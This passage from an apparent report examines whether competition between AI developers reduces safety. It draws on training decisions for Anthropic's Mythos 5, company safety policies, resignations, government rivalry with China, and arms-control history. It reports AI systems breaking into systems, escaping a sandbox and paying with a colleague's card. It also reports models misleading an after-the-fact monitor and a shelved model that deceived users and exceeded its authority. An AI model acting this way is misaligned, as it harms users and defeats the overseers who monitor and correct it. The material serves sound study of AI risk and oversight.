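A model's dispositions come partly from decisions people make while training it, so bad dispositions and bad process are not separate causes of danger. Anthropic's account of how it made Mythos 5 gives a clear example.

Anthropic had prepared training exercises in which a task was impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and another without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic chose the version without them, but is now reasonably confident that this was a mistake and that the exercises were not the main cause of the laziness.

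A later experiment supports this. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from halfway through its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, and continued the training with a wider range of alignment exercises. They scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the halfway point, 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5, and 2.8 in the version trained with the wider range of exercises. The additional alignment training substantially reduced biased reasoning but did not eliminate it.

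It is harder to say whether competition caused the original mistake. Customers who dislike an assistant can switch to another company's, so usability matters, but a monopoly would also want people to enjoy using its product. With more time, Anthropic could at least have run the follow-up experiments before choosing a version.

Flaws in training can also teach a model bad habits directly. In some computer tasks, an error removed the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried reckless or dishonest alternatives, sometimes with a comment that the website was only a simulation. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. These episodes made up only about 0.025% of its training, but a model trained mostly in simulations may learn to treat every situation as simulated.

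To test the effect of such flaws, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit badly designed tasks. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of the company's ordinary models never did. This is good evidence that sloppy training can create dangerous behaviour that better training avoids.

Still, Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5. If the rewards had taught the habit, one would expect it to have become more common during training, but it didn't. It declined in later models before the company began tracking it closely. A developer that doesn't know what caused such an improvement can't count on the next model to improve in the same way.

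In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) had more success finding what works. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas, even though the training had been about other people's problems. Documents explaining how Claude should act and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on examples similar to the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

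If explaining the reasons for good behaviour prepares a model for new situations, a patient developer could make much progress on safety with present methods. But Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often carries over poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow circumstances.

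Opus 5 behaved unevenly in Anthropic's replays. It declined to proceed every time researchers placed it at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, but it almost always went ahead when placed at a similar point in the research model's session. A developer that tested only the first situation would have thought the problem was solved.

### How much safety comes from weakness

Strong outer defences could probably have made up for poor alignment in the models of 2026. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It has since built monitors that can halt a model while it works, and in tests they reliably caught the same behaviour.

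In the most serious case, a second monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning and left only the actions, it flagged about half. An AI can therefore mislead its monitor without intending to. Hiding the reasoning was a simple fix in this case, but a more capable model's actions might look harmless too.

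METR, an organisation that evaluates the dangers of AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not sure its methods would detect a higher risk.

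The review was fairly brief and used only the internal version of the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some of the same weaknesses among its limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

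Protection that comes from a model's limits will shrink as developers make better models, whether or not they have rivals. This is probably the best current evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because it means that most of the protection does not yet come from the methods a careful developer would want to rely on. But a developer with no rivals could stop while its models were still too weak to be a serious threat, and wait for better methods.

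Waiting would help only if the developer could tell when it was safe to continue. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has taught it to do well on the company's tests. A patient developer would start with the same poor methods of measurement but have more time to improve them.

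### The missing comparison

All the frontier developers in these studies are competing, so there is no unhurried developer to compare them with. When a dangerous behaviour persists after training, nobody knows whether a company with ten more years would have removed it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which helps in comparing their practices, but it can't answer this question because all four companies are competing.

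An experiment to separate the two causes would give copies of the same partly trained model to two equally skilled teams with the same compute. One team would have to release its model on a competitor's schedule, while the other could take as long as it liked or never release it. Outside testers would then put both models in situations that neither team had prepared for and that the models could not recognise as tests. The experimenters would repeat the comparison with more capable models.

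The important result would be how the rate of harmful behaviour changed as the patient team spent more time on safety. Suppose the rate started at 40% and halved with each doubling of that time, to 20%, then 10%, then 5%. Haste would then explain most of the danger at that level of ability. If the rate instead fell from 40% to 25%, then 21%, then 20%, it would seem to be approaching a floor that more of the same care could not lower. About half the original hazard would remain, as in the earlier example. If the floor also rose with each more capable model, the case for blaming the technology would be strong.

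Anthropic's experiment with the half-trained Mythos 5 is a small version of this, because the two copies differed mainly in how much alignment training they received. But it measured only one increase in care, and the researchers already knew what kind of failure to look for.

A cheaper approach would be for a company to take a model that is two years out of date, and so no longer matters commercially, and let a team work on it without a deadline. If the team still could not make it behave reliably in unfamiliar situations, competition would be a poor explanation for the failure. If the team succeeded, that would show that work without a deadline can make a model of that strength reliable.

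Cotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Researchers could compare the models trained before and after the slowdown. The comparison would be rough, because methods and tests will have changed too, and a company that slows down for a few months while watching its rivals differs from the patient developer in the no-rivals test.

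None of these comparisons would give a model a real chance to take over, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is the situation that matters, so even a misbehaviour rate of zero in an old model would not refute their argument about superintelligence. Finding that the rate stayed above zero however long a developer worked on the model would be more informative, because a developer that can't make a weak model reliable has little reason to expect success with a much stronger one.

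## Has competition made companies and governments less careful?

Researchers can look at how a company behaved before and after its rivals caught up, but they can't compare it with a leading developer that has no rivals, because none exists.

Google is a good example of competition making a company less careful. By 2021 it had a fluent chatbot called LaMDA, which it kept from the public, partly because it might give false or offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about ten weeks later Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, although chatbots still gave false answers. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that an employee who tested Bard before its launch had called it "a pathological liar".

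OpenAI later seems to have hurried in the same way. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of the company's newer models got only days. By then several companies had models about as good as OpenAI's. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster, and a company that releases frequent small upgrades does have less to test each time. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. The same spring, Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available.

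### Promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic now mention their competitors in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

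There is some logic in the clause. If anyone can already use a dangerous system, a second company that holds back a similar one prevents little extra harm. Two companies that both followed the clause also could not lower each other's standards, because each would have to stay more careful than the other. But one careless developer could release all the others from their usual standards, and they could then be only slightly more careful than that developer.

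According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and separately recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

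It does make some conditional promises about "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
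| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their level of safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor is careless, or nobody can tell | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

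The last row is the dangerous case in the race models, where a leader takes fewer precautions because a competitor is close behind. It is also the most likely case, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead may therefore seldom apply, even if its models reach the threshold.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He thought the old commitments had improved safety because Anthropic was reluctant to break them, but he preferred an open retreat to pretending that the experiment was working. Anthropic now promises less than it did in 2023 but discloses more. The new policy requires regular public reports on risk and aims for outside review of them, which led to METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report.

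### Staff who resigned

Some of the people best placed to judge the companies have resigned and criticized them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

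Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than an outsider's because the person in charge of safety reports would know if the company were rushing them. But people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, and a bad culture can have causes other than competition. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

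Resignations can also make a company less careful if the people most likely to object to a dangerous release leave first. In October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies, which might have this effect if many did.

### Two models held back

OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back for safety reasons in the same autumn, which is the best evidence that companies can stay careful while competing.

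OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company found high levels of deception in the model and that it went beyond what people had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting what it had done.

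OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company gave two reasons for concern, the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its coming Astra model might be Critical in hacking ability. What it did next makes the record look more mixed:

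| Date in 2026 | Event at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| July | Its models break into Hugging Face's systems during a test |
| 18 August | It announces that it is slowing the development of its strongest models |
| 1 September | It rates Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level |
| Early September | It releases GPT-6 Astra with added safeguards |
| Late September | It releases two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
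| 28 September | It confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model is rated Critical because, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy allows the release of such a model if the safeguards are good enough, and the company released this one within about three weeks of announcing a slowdown.

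OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by shelving GPT-6.1. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes the company as releasing models at breakneck speed. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and they had a newer version by mid-November. Customers would probably have minded GPT-6.1's faults, too, because few people want an assistant that deceives them. A model that customers loved, but that might be dangerous in ways they would never notice, would be a harder test of a company's caution.

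The timing may have mattered too. Beaumont (2026) points out in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI confirmed the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and the industry was under new pressure to show that it could behave responsibly. Even so, OpenAI gave up an upgrade while Anthropic was beating it. A company that cared only about its position would have been tempted to release the model and fix it later.

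Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a new model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety projects. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

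Dario Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial and said it was not a response to any particular incident. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By Raschka's measure, Anthropic's lead over the best open-weight Chinese model was only 93 days. The delay would use up almost half of that lead if the Chinese company kept its pace and Anthropic's release slipped by the full six weeks.

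The six-week delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's own speed. METR estimated in the autumn that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a new generation normally took 26 weeks (an invented figure), the delay would extend that to 32, and Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.6 times as fast as the year before.

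Outsiders also can't easily tell how much work has stopped. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be egregious, and that somebody would expose it. A third, Roger Dearnaley, thought transferring researchers was a real sacrifice. But he noted that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time to safety problems that autumn, and suspected that Anthropic had become less worried about Chinese companies catching up.

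If Dearnaley is right, Anthropic slowed down when it had unusually little to lose by doing so. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company whose head was calling for a slower pace was also in the lead. The model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts roughly this behavior, because a leader in that model takes more care when its lead is bigger. A delay by the leader therefore can't refute the theory that competition reduces care. A six-week delay by a company in third or fourth place would be much better evidence against it.

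Much of the caution also came after something had gone wrong. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its models with tools, because the July attack showed that isolated computing environments were not enough. Anthropic's delay was more preventive, although the company had disclosed four break-ins by its own models earlier in the year.

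### Safety as a commercial advantage

Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies can also compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

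This is one chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, but some of the spread is documented. Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, and other companies adopted similar frameworks. GovAI credits these frameworks with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's influence could also make companies less careful, since one that wanted to drop its own promise to pause could now point to Anthropic's example.

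Amodei also admits that a company can do more to raise others' safety standards when it leads, but that leading speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off if Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, as he believes they are. Other companies would then copy both its speed and its inadequate precautions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* shows how much competing companies can differ on safety. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and survey responses from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got grades in the D range. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and is not neutral, and the grades depend on disclosure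 as well as safety.

The leading companies do better on safety than the rest, so competition has not pushed everyone down to the same level. They may do better because they have more resources to spend on it, or because safety helps them attract staff and customers. But no company got higher than a D for its preparations against existential risk, a kind of safety that customers can't see and so don't reward.

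Investors might punish a company for slowing down. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), Stuart Russell says he believes each head of a leading AI company "wants to disarm" but can't do it alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove the person responsible. Anthropic's six-week delay was a small test of this. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, when the company had been on the stock market for only 11 days. One day's trading is weak evidence, since shares move for many reasons and a six-week delay is far from disarmament, but it suggests that a short delay doesn't necessarily frighten investors.

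### What rivalry has done to governments

President Trump has given competition as a reason for less oversight. According to Ferguson, the White House planned to issue an order on voluntary model reviews on 21 May 2026, but Trump postponed it, telling reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

Companies and investors had been making the same case. Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen's investment firm, argued that AI rules would help China gain superiority, and raised more than $125 million in a year. Politico attributed the postponement to opposition from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI. Some of these people would probably have opposed regulation even if China had no AI industry, so rivalry may have given them a better argument for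 a position they already held. Ferguson also notes that the American government's centre for AI standards has a budget of $10 million, less than a senior researcher can earn at a leading company.

The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for asking for limits on the military's use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

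On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. A federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

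Whatever the courts decide, the dispute gives other companies a reason not to ask for similar limits. It is weaker evidence that rivalry with China made the government careless. Armed forces generally dislike letting a supplier limit how they use its product, and a government with no foreign rival might still want AI for surveillance at home. Rivalry probably made the Pentagon less patient, since it was trying to build an "AI-first" force quickly, but nobody has shown that it would have agreed to Anthropic's terms without that rivalry.

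### What China is racing for

Americans who argue for developing AI quickly usually assume that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers industry, science, health care and public services, and sets a target "penetration rate" for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder has long said his company is working towards AGI.

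Plans can change or hide a project, so computing capacity is a useful check. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Huawei's site is one of the largest in China. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

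The figure compares two sites rather than two countries. A Chinese company could train a model across several sites or rent computers abroad, and a state could concentrate its chips in one project. Still, a country rushing to build superintelligence would want enormous data centres, and China doesn't seem to have them. American export controls are part of the reason, so the lack of capacity is better evidence of what China can do now than of what its leaders want.

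Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than one would guess from a 7% figure. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale" through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

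The answer affects how much of its lead America would lose by slowing down. A company that mainly copies the leader would slow down too, at least near the frontier, because it would have less to copy. If Chinese companies rely mostly on their own research, they would keep advancing. The American official's view therefore undermines the common claim that China would overtake America during a pause. People who want both tighter controls on distillation and a faster American programme rarely mention this.

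Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh them, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

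China's aims may matter less for safety than what Americans believe about them. A mistaken belief that China was close to superintelligence could start a rush like the American missile build-up of the 1950s. Competition has not stopped China from regulating AI. Bove lists China and the European Union among the powers that have taken a harder line, although many Chinese rules cover political content and would do little to prevent a loss of control.

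### Whether they would have been careful without rivals

One way to test whether competition caused a decision is to ask whether the reason for it would still exist without rivals. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause, that others would carry on, would disappear. OpenAI's clause about careless competitors would have no use, and Trump would have needed another reason to postpone his order. Google would have had no ChatGPT to respond to. The Pentagon would probably still want unrestricted use, and any faults in OpenAI's culture that came from its managers would probably remain.

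Stated reasons can be excuses. A company that wants to sell a product sooner can blame reckless competitors, which sounds better than admitting that it wants the money. A monopoly would want the money too, but it would lose less by waiting. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month. If a monopoly delays it by three months for tests, it puts off $3 billion in revenue but keeps its customers. A company with rivals may lose some of those customers for good, along with staff who want to work on the best models.

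Competition probably explains a good deal of the rushed testing and the retreat from unconditional promises, but much less of the ignorance about how to make AI safe. A developer without competitors might even have less reason to fix visible faults, because unhappy customers could not switch to another product.

Anthropic wrote in its explanation of the policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", but it seemed likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic withdrew its promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, and might have kept it if it could have relied on them to pause as well.

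## Past and present attempts to restrain a dangerous technology together

Scientists and governments have tried several times since 1945 to restrain dangerous technologies together, with mixed results. Barrat's two models, the Asilomar conference and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), are among these attempts.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, recombinant DNA, into bacteria that copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to use DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues worried about what might happen if the viral DNA got into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause the riskiest kinds of experiment until scientists could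 discuss them at an international meeting.

As far as anyone knows, researchers complied with the request, although no law required it and nobody inspected the laboratories. About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in February 1975. Some wanted no rules, including James Watson, who had signed the letter. Most agreed to resume the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

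The pause was fairly easy to keep. It lasted about seven months and affected a small community whose members knew one another's work. Anyone who broke it would have had trouble publishing the results. No company was yet selling anything made with the technique.

The rules came under strain once fame and money were at stake. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a Harvard group to copy the rat gene for insulin, and they used a carrier molecule that the institutes had not yet approved. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. By then experience suggested that most of the experiments were much less dangerous than people had feared, and the institutes soon began to relax the rules. It therefore remains unknown whether biologists would have held back for years from a technique that was both dangerous and very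 profitable.

AI researchers held a meeting of their own at Asilomar in 2017. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the heads of AI laboratories agreed to the resulting principles, as did researchers who doubt that AI could cause extinction, such as Yann LeCun. One principle was that developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". But the principles set no threshold or penalty, and no single funder could make them a condition of funding.

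### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and send inspectors to every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

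Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, then work out how to check compliance. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had their bombs, whereas Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. In December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

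Historians disagree about whether any plan could have worked, since in 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. The Americans also did little to win his trust, and tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. The same difficulty could arise with AI whenever one side is ahead, because the leader wants proof before it gives anything up, and the follower doesn't want to stop while behind.

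The IAEA, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed. It promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspections became more important after 1968, when countries began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons that signed it promised not to acquire them and to let the agency account for their nuclear material. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

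In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them and so gave up less by signing. But the treaty did make cheating harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, and producing either usually requires a large plant.

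Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited, and the inspectors discovered its extent only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

The treaty required the least of the countries in the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but they kept building their own until together they had more than 60,000 warheads. Barrat's version of the agency would have a harder job than the IAEA because it would have to restrain the leading AI developers themselves. The IAEA mainly monitors countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

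The superpowers first limited their own missiles in 1972, when they froze the number of long-range launchers. Each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. But the agreement didn't limit warheads, and both sides went on to fit several to each missile, so the number of warheads they could launch rose steeply while the agreement held.

### Biological weapons

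The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they created no agency to carry out inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Nixon had already ended the American programme for offensive biological weapons in 1969. The weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear bombs, and poorer countries might copy them if the Americans showed they worked. The United States therefore gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention.

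Soviet leaders judged biological weapons differently. Around the time they joined the Biological Weapons Convention, they were expanding their weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that was supposed to make civilian drugs and vaccines. It grew to employ tens of thousands of people. Some who worked on the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

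Inspections might not have caught the weapons programme, because equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Diplomats spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching countries that cheated. AI has a similar problem, since the computers that answer customers' questions can also help develop the next model.

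### The call for a pause in 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. But according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to sign, and he founded a new AI company, xAI, the same month the letter was published.

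No leading laboratory announced a pause. But Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have come close to doing what the letter asked without agreeing to it. Outsiders could not have distinguished such a pause from the normal gap between two models.

Company heads were more willing to sign statements that didn't restrict them. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a summit in Britain that November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic harm. At a summit in Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, but each could set its own limits. The Future of Life Institute went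 much further in October 2025, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 pause made little sense. The models of the time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, he writes, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His argument is fair for research on the models but less convincing for institutions, because governments could have used the time to start working out how to limit AI development and check compliance. They had made little progress on this by 2026.

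### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026 employees of several competing companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), about AI that automates AI research. They thought that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that the world might need "the option to buy time". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of progress.

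"Pacing the Frontier" called for a way to slow AI development but did not say when it should be used. The published text carries 1,171 signatures, and the congressman Josh Gottheimer put the number above 1,300 a week later, in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026). Signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) called it a striking statement for an industry under such commercial pressure. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI also supported it as a company, saying that the world might one day need to slow AI development.

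The signatories gave much the same reason as Barrat for not having slowed down already. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

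Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but many of the signatories seem to want to slow down if others do, so assurance that others will slow down may matter more than penalties. Signing required little of them, though, so it is weak evidence of what their companies would do if slowing down meant losing customers.

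### What company heads proposed in September

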